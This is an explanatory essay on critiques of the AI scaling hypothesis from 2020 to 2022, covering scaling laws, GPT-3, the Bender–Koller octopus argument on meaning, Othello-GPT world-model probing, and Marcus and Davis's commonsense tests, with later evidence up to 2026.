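# Objections to the scaling hypothesis in AI, 2020–2022, and how they fared

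## What the scaling hypothesis claimed and what its critics disputed

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks will acquire general intelligence if researchers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers to improve the program's answers. Between 2020 and 2022, the idea went from a fringe view in AI research to part of several large laboratories' plans. Its critics included linguists, cognitive scientists, researchers in symbolic AI (programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols) and many machine learning academics. For quite different reasons, they thought the hypothesis was wrong, or true only in a sense that didn't matter much.

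### Loss and the scaling laws

The argument was mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The model generates text by selecting a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

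Loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, one in ten gives 2.3, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is the same quantity in another form. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of 10, meaning the model does about as well as someone guessing at random among ten equally likely tokens.

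In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happens to loss as models grow. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the results fell on smooth curves. For a model with N parameters, ample data and as much training as it can use, the curve was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

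Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by 5%. The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.6 for one with 175 billion, which is 117 times the size. Perplexity therefore falls from about ten to about five, equivalent to choosing among five equally likely options instead of ten.

Loss also followed a power law in data and in computing power, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The proportions of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on the loss. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss requires about a million times as much computing power. Both supporters and critics of the scaling laws could cite that figure.

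Kaplan and colleagues were fairly careful in their claims. They had no theory of why the curves took this form. The curves had to flatten eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly, and their extrapolations contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, which became a separate dispute.

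*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) wrongly recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a bigger model and rather little on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on training runs for over 400 models, concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and that the big models of the day had been trained on far too little text. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat models of 175, 280 and 530 billion across a wide range of tests. The parameter count, the figure usually quoted in 2020, was therefore a poor guide to how far a model had been scaled up.

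### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, made the scaling hypothesis a subject of public argument. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type, and it trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Its design was nearly the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

The way GPT-3 picked up tasks surprised people. The usual practice was fine-tuning, which meant training a pretrained model further on thousands of labelled examples of a task. With GPT-3, a user could instead type a few worked examples into the prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters. Given four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word alone, the model would translate the fifth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) called this few-shot learning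 and found that the benefit of adding examples generally grew with the size of the model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which matched or beat systems fine-tuned for that test.

In LAMBADA, another of their tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. One group of critics had noticed that a recent doubling of model size raised scores on it by just 1.5%, and concluded that more hardware and more data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86.4% with them, against a previous best of 68%. But it was little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, or whether two sentences use a word in the same sense.

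Brown and colleagues themselves wrote that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits, because training treats every token as equally important and gives the model no contact with the physical world. They suggested learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) and adding images. They also couldn't say whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised ones it had seen in training.

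### From falling loss to general intelligence

The best-known statement of the stronger view was *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on many different problems. Branwen contrasted this with a "weak" version, attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, in which general intelligence requires researchers to find the right algorithms for each part of the mind, one part at a time, and then scale them up.

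Branwen argued that predicting text could produce something like intelligence because "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". On this account, a model first learns which letters are common, which takes its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning to spell brings the error down to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it to around 2. After that the gains become tiny; always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People score about 0.7 on the same task, and the gap between models and people consists of everything the models still get wrong, such as having a dead character speak ten sentences later or ice cream melt in a freezer. To close the gap, a model has to learn whatever it takes to avoid those mistakes.

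Proponents of scaling also argued that a network will memorise sums at first, because a table of them takes less space to store than the procedure for addition. But the internet contains more sums than any table can hold, so with enough data the procedure takes less space than the table.

The essay is more doubtful than its reputation suggests. Branwen wrote that the argument from prediction had always felt like a magic trick, and that training might need more text than exists or networks might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. Branwen was persuaded by GPT-3's results but still acknowledged that nobody had predicted in numbers which abilities would appear when. The essay also overstates the improvement by saying that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter,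 from 2.3 to 1.73. The smaller drop arguably supports the claim that small reductions in loss can bring large changes in ability, but it also makes abilities harder to predict from the loss curve.

These claims go well beyond the prediction that loss will keep falling. A critic can accept the scaling curves entirely and still deny that scaling will produce general intelligence, or even reliable arithmetic.

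The weaker claim has done well. Two years after GPT-3, Branwen's follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), reported that the curves had still not bent, though it described scaling as a minority view among researchers. Its forecasts were mixed. It expected the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and the release of ChatGPT proved this wrong within months. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on OpenAI's own unpublished code. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took them as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about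 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. These figures track loss by date, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better data or methods. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a power law predicts that loss will fall gradually more slowly. A sevenfold speed-up suggests that something else changed, or that spending on computing rose very sharply.

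### What the critics objected to

Linguists argued that a program trained only on the forms of words cannot learn what they mean. Cognitive scientists pointed out that children learn from a tiny fraction of the text used to train models, yet still develop a working understanding of objects, causes and other people's minds. Researchers in symbolic AI held that reliable reasoning needs explicit rules and variables, which they did not expect a network to develop from examples. Some machine learning academics suspected that high test scores came from accidental cues in the test data, and others thought deliberate reasoning would require new kinds of network. Researchers in AI ethics objected to the energy use and expense of training, and to the use of unexamined text as training data.

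These critics made three sorts of claim, often more than one at a time. Some predicted that scaled-up models would fail at a particular task. The LAMBADA remark was close to such a prediction, and researchers could rebut it within months with a bigger model.

Other objections are that the models lack something, such as meaning, causal knowledge or symbols, however well they score. A good result does much less to settle these. Branwen asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted text as well as a person does. Someone who thinks that meaning requires a connection between words and the world will say that this is easy to deny, because their objection was never about prediction. Such an objection becomes testable only when the critic also says what a system without the missing ingredient could never do. Several critics made such predictions, which later models could confirm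 or refute.

The remaining objections are that scaling costs too much, does harm, or draws money and talent from better research. They could be right even if the scaling hypothesis is true. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million and treated the worry about cost as absurd next to what governments spend on big science. But the scaling laws imply that each further reduction in loss costs many times more than the one before, and an academic group could not afford even the first.

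### How to judge them from 2026

Three questions apply to every case:

- Could anyone have tested the claim, and did its author say what result would count against it?
- Did the predicted failure persist in later models?
- If it went away, was more of the same training enough, or did the method change?

Passing a test is weak evidence of a model's ability if the answers were in its training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in. They later found 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) in the data. Leaving out the suspect items lowered the score by only 2.6%, so memorization probably didn't account for most of GPT-3's success on that test, but critics had good reason to ask whether it did.

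The last question is the hardest to answer, because the leading systems of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. GPT-3 went through only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with fine-tuning on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of the model's replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and so use far more computing power on each question. Many can also search the web, or write a program, run it and read the result.

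These changes came close together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the heavier reinforcement learning, the written-out reasoning and the extra computing at answer time within the same few months, and finds that progress sped up around then on three of its four measures. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

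Pachocki holds that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. As a rough check on that, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured how fast reasoning models with public parameters improve when the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. They improved about 52% as fast as the best public models do overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the figure carries over to the private models at the frontier. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss, the quantity that the scaling laws describe. That fits fairly well with Branwen's version of the hypothesis, since the 2020 essay already imagined simple reinforcement learning on top of large networks, but less well with the expectation that next-token prediction would be enough by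 itself.

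## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that language models lack something essential came from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argued that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The paper won the prize for best theme paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 came out. Its subject was the previous generation of models, mainly GPT-2 and Google's BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Researchers and journalists had begun to write that such models "understand" or "comprehend" language, and Bender and Koller thought this was plainly wrong.

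### Form, intent and conventional meaning

In this argument, form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it always concerns something outside language. It can be about a physical object, such as the window in "Open the window!", or about something in an abstract or imaginary world, such as a bank account or a file system.

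Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents. Each pair (e, i) in M consists of an expression e and an intent i that it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

Conventional meaning lies between the expression and the intent, and stays the same every time anyone uses the expression. It is also a relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of conventional meanings. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener works back from the expression to its conventional meaning, and from there to the intent, using the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to work out that this is a pose with one hand inside the coat.

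Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains expressions but not their intents or conventional meanings, so they argue that the model cannot learn which intents or meanings go with which expressions. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions. The model needs grounding, a connection between words and the things or situations they are about.

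Bender and Koller also appealed to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief play with a Mandarin speaker but not from broadcasts. These findings are decent evidence about children, but much weaker evidence about a learner that works differently and reads thousands of times more words than any child hears.

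### The octopus and the Java code

In the paper's famous story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

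At first this works, because A mostly wants to chat about the day and replies to small talk only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope. But it may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B tended to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A might accept it, but only because A supplies all the meaning.

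Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has no idea what A is talking about. Bender and Koller write that it would fail the test at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A before A could notice.

A more constrained version replaces English with Java, a programming language. A Java program has an easily stated meaning, the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees a program run, and is then asked to execute one. In a companion case, a model gets English text and a huge set of photos with nothing linking the two, and must say how many dogs in a new photo are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculously unfair, but use them to show what the training data leaves out.

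The paper makes two claims. One is that a system trained on form alone doesn't learn meaning, whatever it can do. The other is that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the debate, points out that this second claim separates Bender and Koller from the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle assumes that a man could answer questions in Chinese perfectly by following rules, and argues that he still wouldn't understand the language. Bender and Koller expected the system's answers to break down. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) later retold the octopus story in a form closer to Searle's, in which the people might never notice the switch, and still concluded that the messages mean something only to their human readers.

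As a prediction, though, "some test" is very weak, because it doesn't name the test and no list of passed tests can refute it. Bender said during the conference that the point was to show what is missing from a model's input, not really whether the octopus could fool A. The paper also discussed translation systems that researchers had built from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if those systems ever matched ordinary ones, the surprising consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They would then keep their thesis and stop treating translation as a test of understanding.

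### What GPT-3 did with the bear and the sum

In the appendices, Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, as part of a story in which a survivalist offers advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear, run to the store, wait for the bear to leave and then give her all the sticks. In another, it was to place the sticks over your head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". They attributed these answers to GPT-2 not knowing what the words meant.

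They also had GPT-2 continue the phrase "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, then six, then switched to dialogue. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". The natural reading is that no pure language model could do the sum. They had defined a language model as anything trained only on string prediction, and they explained the failure by saying that arithmetic is a world external to language, which would be just as true of a bigger model. The word "current" leaves a little room to read the claim as one about the models of 2019.

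That claim was wrong before the conference opened. GPT-3 was a pure language model in the paper's sense, and Brown and colleagues had already reported that it answered every two-digit addition in their test correctly. Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on it and, as Michael reports, it got the arithmetic right. "Three plus five equals eight" must appear on the web many times, so the right answer is poor evidence that GPT-3 knew what three was, but the claim was about what such models could do.

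The bear example is less clear. With some coaxing, Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice out of GPT-3. Michael wasn't impressed, because the training data almost certainly included text about handling wildlife, and the story was meant to show B coping with something new. He thought GPT-2's failures in the original experiment were about equally weak evidence. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a page that opens with a man shouting about a bear need not go on to give sound advice, so a model could have the relevant knowledge and still write a silly story.

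Today's chatbots answer both questions well without special prompting. But they are a worse test of the thesis than GPT-3 was, because their developers trained them on much more than text prediction.

### How much text reveals about what it describes

A better objection to the Java case is that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether a function gives the right output for a given input. The text therefore does contain inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this but replied that a human developer would have to equip the learner to find and interpret the tests, which amounts to partial grounding.

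That reply looks weak. As Michael notes, when a model has read a test up to the point where the expected value of f(x) comes next, predicting the next token is mostly a matter of working out f(x). The model doesn't need to be told that tests are special. Code also contains less direct clues, such as the fact that programmers almost always index an array with a number that falls inside it, which is some evidence of what the arithmetic producing that number does.

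Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far clues like these could take a perfect learner. In their setting, each expression e in a language L has a value in each context κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧. The learner can question an oracle, an imaginary device that is never wrong, about whether two expressions have the same value in a context:

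$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The oracle is an idealised version of all the assertions that truthful programmers might write, so it gives the learner more than any real text would. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program, with no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the program is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

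This is possible for one class of languages, the "strongly transparent" ones, where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string that the oracle identifies as equal to it, so two expressions with the same value get the same number.

Ordinary code isn't like that, because x can be 2 in one program and 3 in the next, and English pronouns vary in a similar way. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages that are all Python except for a hidden number M, which may be infinite. In each program a function returns whether some number n is less than M. The learner has to represent that function and the constant True so that comparing the representations correctly shows whether the two are equal for every n. If M is infinite, the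 function always returns True. But the learner can make only finitely many queries. If the largest n it tests is 1,000, every answer would have been the same had M been 1,001. Whatever its method, the learner therefore produces the same representations for both languages and must be wrong about one of them for larger n.

The proof supports the octopus argument less than the paper's title suggests. Merrill and colleagues expect something similar to hold for natural language but say they haven't proved it. They allow the learner no mistakes, and they note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M with a quick search. They don't mention that letting the learner run the programs wouldn't help, because each run reveals only whether one n is below M, information the oracle already provides. The learner fails because finite evidence can't rule out every alternative, and that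 is also true for a learner that can see and touch things.

Michael's own example is about colour. In it, the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, but it doesn't know what light, warm or vivid mean. It swims ashore and asks A to demonstrate those few words. It can then use "lavender" correctly, even though it has never encountered the word alongside anything purple. Michael's view is that it learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land. Bender conceded something close to this at the conference, saying that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle get a long way using the structure of language.

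If so, it matters how little grounding is enough. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that language models' word embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode words) can be mapped onto embeddings from vision models accurately enough to retrieve a visual concept from its text representation. This bears directly on the case of the model with a pile of unlabelled photos. Anyone who fits such a map using matched words and pictures has supplied some grounding. But if networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures learn much the same structure, a small amount of grounding can link many words to what they depict, because the language model has already learned most of that structure from text alone.

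### Whether meaning requires reference

Most philosophers who replied challenged the definition of meaning. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, set out three views of what understanding a language is. Internalists think it means having the right internal representations and retrieving them in response to words. Referentialists think it means being in a position to know what would make a sentence true. Pragmatists think it means only having a reliable disposition to use language properly.

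Potts and colleagues think Bender and Koller mix two standards. The octopus fails by a referentialist standard, since its words don't connect to coconuts, and Bender and Koller then expect the failure to show up in how it uses language. Potts and colleagues agree that this particular octopus is missing crucial information, but they don't think much follows about models in general, because the data needn't be text. If the cable also carried images, sound and sensor readings, the octopus might have a practical problem getting enough data, but perhaps no problem in principle.

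Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the view that meaning requires reference. They defend conceptual role semantics, on which a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts in the mind. People understand justice and prime numbers, for example, though they can't point at either. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, finding out whether a model has meanings would require examining how its internal states relate to one another. The octopus argument reasons instead from a model's training data and objective, which would not settle the question.

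*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which takes the sceptical side, says the account is most natural for logical words like "and" and "not", which don't refer to anything. A few rules of inference seem to give the whole meaning of "and". From two sentences you may infer their conjunction, and from the conjunction you may infer either sentence. It is much less obvious that relations to other words give the whole meaning of "coconut".

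Another reply is that people can refer to things they have had no contact with. They refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, without having perceived either, because they belong to a community in which the names have a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with the suggestion that language models may inherit reference in the same way, because they are trained on what that community wrote. The suggestion depends on whether a model takes part in the community's use of a word or merely records it. People who borrow a name usually intend to use it for whatever others use it for, and it is hard to say what would count as such an intention in a network that predicts text.

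Recent work has mostly made it more explicit that the argument depends on how meaning is defined. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. On this analysis, models arguably have something like sense even if they lack reference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the later phrase "stochastic parrot" works as an argument only if meaning has to involve something external to the speaker. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had already called the octopus thesis convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others, and complained that people often miscited it.

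Later models haven't refuted the central thesis, and it's hard to see how they could. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, then a system exposed only to language lacks it more or less by definition. That is a reasonable way to define meaning, but it is little help in predicting what the system will be able to do.

### Othello-GPT and the search for world models

Researchers can examine a model's internal states directly. In the standard example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, each a token naming a square, and learned to continue them. It had no picture of the board and was not given the rules, so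 it was in much the same position as the octopus, with the game in place of the islands.

Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. It might have done so by relying on many surface patterns, so Li and colleagues tested whether it was keeping track of the board. They used probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal activations partway through a game to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, recovered the board accurately. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, did poorly.

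That left room for doubt, because a flexible enough probe might be computing the board from traces of the move list. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activations so that the probe would read a different board. In at least some situations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This shows that the network uses the board information, while the probe's reading alone shows only that the information is present.

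The linear probes turned out to have done poorly because they were looking for the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Black and white swap those roles every turn, so a linear probe for fixed colours does poorly. A linear probe for the relative categories works, and simple vector addition can control the network's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since examined the question in several other language models, using new probing methods.

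Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network may use more than one circuit to predict legal moves near the end of a game, so the board representation may not fully explain how it plays. Othello is also an unusually favorable test case, because the list of moves completely determines the position. No amount of text about coconuts determines everything about them, and people lie, joke and write fiction. Results on ordinary language models partly answer this objection. In the best-known, Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2, which was trained on ordinary text, encodes places and dates in a roughly linear way.

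Some philosophers have taken such findings as a reply to the octopus argument. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces to Søgaard the idea that a model's internal states may be about the world because the relations among them mirror relations in the world. A committed referentialist will object that a map can match a coastline by accident without being a map of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that two models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

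The experiments do more to weaken a supporting step in the argument. Bender and Koller said that to keep up good replies without meaning, even an octopus with plenty of text would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. Othello-GPT's training data never included the board, but the model learned to represent it because doing so made the next move easier to predict. This is a third possibility between grounded understanding and a giant lookup table, and proponents of scaling had predicted it.

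### Images, ratings and actions

Most leading systems of 2026 no longer meet the argument's premise. They train on images as well as text, which Potts and colleagues thought was the most viable route to language understanding. Bender and Koller also listed dialogues annotated with whether the communication succeeded as a possible source of grounding. People's ratings of a chatbot's replies are similar, since a rating gives some indication of whether the reply served what the person wanted. And a model that writes a program, runs it and gets a reward when the output is right receives the information about program outputs that the Java model lacked.

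Defenders can fairly say that the field ended up doing roughly what the paper recommended. Bender and Koller called adding perception and interaction an exciting avenue, and allowed that large language models might be important components of a full solution. Opponents can reply that GPT-3 had neither perception nor interaction and was already far more capable than the appendices led anyone to expect.

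It is hard to say how much the grounding contributed. If Pachocki is right that pretraining accounts for most of a model's ability, the grounding that came later may have been closer to Michael's few colour words than to the missing half of language. But pretraining now often includes images, so its contribution doesn't show what text alone can do. A clean test would need a model built at 2026 scale and trained only to predict text, and the companies that can afford to train one have strong commercial reasons to add images and other training.

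## Hand-written commonsense tests of GPT-3

Bender and Koller had tried a few prompts on GPT-2 to illustrate an argument about meaning. In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported trying many more on GPT-3. Both thought that language models lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, bodies and people that lets someone guess what will happen next. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, they argued that a hundred times more data had made GPT-3 more fluent than GPT-2 but only slightly better at understanding, and that nobody could trust what it wrote.

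### The prompts and the scores

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the tests for them. Most prompts were the beginning of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. The full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), lists 157 tests using about 80 prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts at two settings, one where GPT-3 always picks the most likely next token and one that adds some randomness. The prompts called for reasoning about biology, physical objects, time, space, perception, psychology and social life. Marcus and Davis counted 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

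In the best-known prompt, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 wrote this because similar words often follow phrases like "so you drink it", whereas an intelligent reader would have considered whether grape juice is dangerous.

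Marcus and Davis's record gives this explanation some support. It includes the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice, and with randomness turned off, the drinker ends up in hospital in all three versions. They marked those three as successes, but the choice of liquid seems to have made little difference. On the other hand, the story sounds like one about poison, since a writer has few other reasons to mention the drinker's cold. A person asked to finish the story rather than assess the drink might also kill the drinker.

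In another prompt, you want to serve a dinner party in the living room, but the dining room table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's answer was to remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Marcus and Davis wrote that you would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. They added that a table saw is built into a work table and can't cut a door that is still standing.

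That answer is hard to defend. But at the other setting GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. The magazine printed only the failure. It did the same with a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, where one continuation changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America and the other was fine. The article linked to the full record, which included the better answers, but most readers presumably didn't look.

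### What such a sample can show

Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be difficult for current language technology. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably without keeping a record of them. They disclosed all this and described their own totals as "essentially meaningless".

Without a record of the discarded prompts, the published results can't establish GPT-3's overall success rate. Suppose GPT-3 handled 40 of the 80 published prompts well and would also have handled all the discarded ones. Its overall success rate would be 60% if Marcus and Davis discarded 20 prompts, and 95% if they discarded 720. The successes are also hard to interpret, because GPT-3 would have failed every test on the list if AI Dungeon had behaved exactly like it.

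Even the filtered sample showed that GPT-3 made some absurd mistakes on easy material, in every kind of reasoning that Marcus and Davis tried, and this supported their warning against relying on it. But to show that scale had helped "only a bit", they would have needed to run the same unfiltered prompts on GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, came closer to this comparison by giving GPT-3 prompts on which Marcus had reported that GPT-2 failed. GPT-3 handled them well, although the prompt had first described it as Stephen Hawking, answering clearly and correctly.

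Defenders of GPT-3 also objected to how its answers were graded. In one prompt, you try to drink cold soup using your eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had you ask your neighbor to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis called this a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, although the prompt already described something nobody does. They marked another continuation as a failure because it moved on from a cat to a pig, a normal change between two paragraphs of a story. As with Bender and Koller's bear story, Marcus and Davis graded a text to be continued as if it were a reasoning problem.

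The more general objection was that a failed prompt doesn't prove a missing ability. If a model gives the right answer under some wording, and guessing can't explain it, it must have the relevant knowledge. If it gives a wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge, but it may also have misread the prompt, or random sampling may have picked an unlikely word. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell et al.), Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, similarly suggested that GPT-3 might know how to judge whether one statement follows from another, but have scored poorly because it didn't understand what the prompt was asking.

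Marcus and Davis had expected the reply that a different prompt would work. They reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered two options, safe and dangerous. They argued that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good point about reliability, and anyone who wanted medical advice from GPT-3 should have taken it seriously. It is weaker support for their stronger claim, that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". The reworded prompt doesn't refute that claim either, since random guessing between two options would give the right answer half the time.

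### Re-runs and leaked answers

In early 2022 Gary Smith, an economist and another critic of AI, tried two of the Marcus and Davis prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In the new completions, the solution was to serve dinner in the dining room, and the cigarette spoiled the taste of the lemonade. Some of his own questions that had produced nonsense in January got sensible answers in March. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, and he concluded that they were correcting bad answers by hand. OpenAI denied this, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. The contractors had written and rated example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune the model.

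That June, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the newer model the six failed prompts from the magazine article. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) scored it four and a half out of six. In one of the model's answers, you take the legs off the table, and in another, you sip the mixed juice to see whether it tastes bad. The model still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander concluded that critics find errors, a bigger model fixes them, and the critics find new ones.

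Davis and Marcus then ran nearly the whole list again, and found much less improvement:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Some answers did get worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five.

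Their criticism of Alexander's method is right, and randomness makes it stronger, since an answer that was partly bad luck will tend to improve on a second try. But their own comparison used such small samples that chance could easily explain a change of five percentage points, or the lack of a bigger one. They also seem to have marked more strictly in 2022, when a success had to be free of factual errors and significant faults of style. They failed one continuation because, after sensibly suggesting that you ask the waiter for a spoon, it added that you might ask for a fork or a straw. They did agree that the new model wandered less and that its mistakes were subtler.

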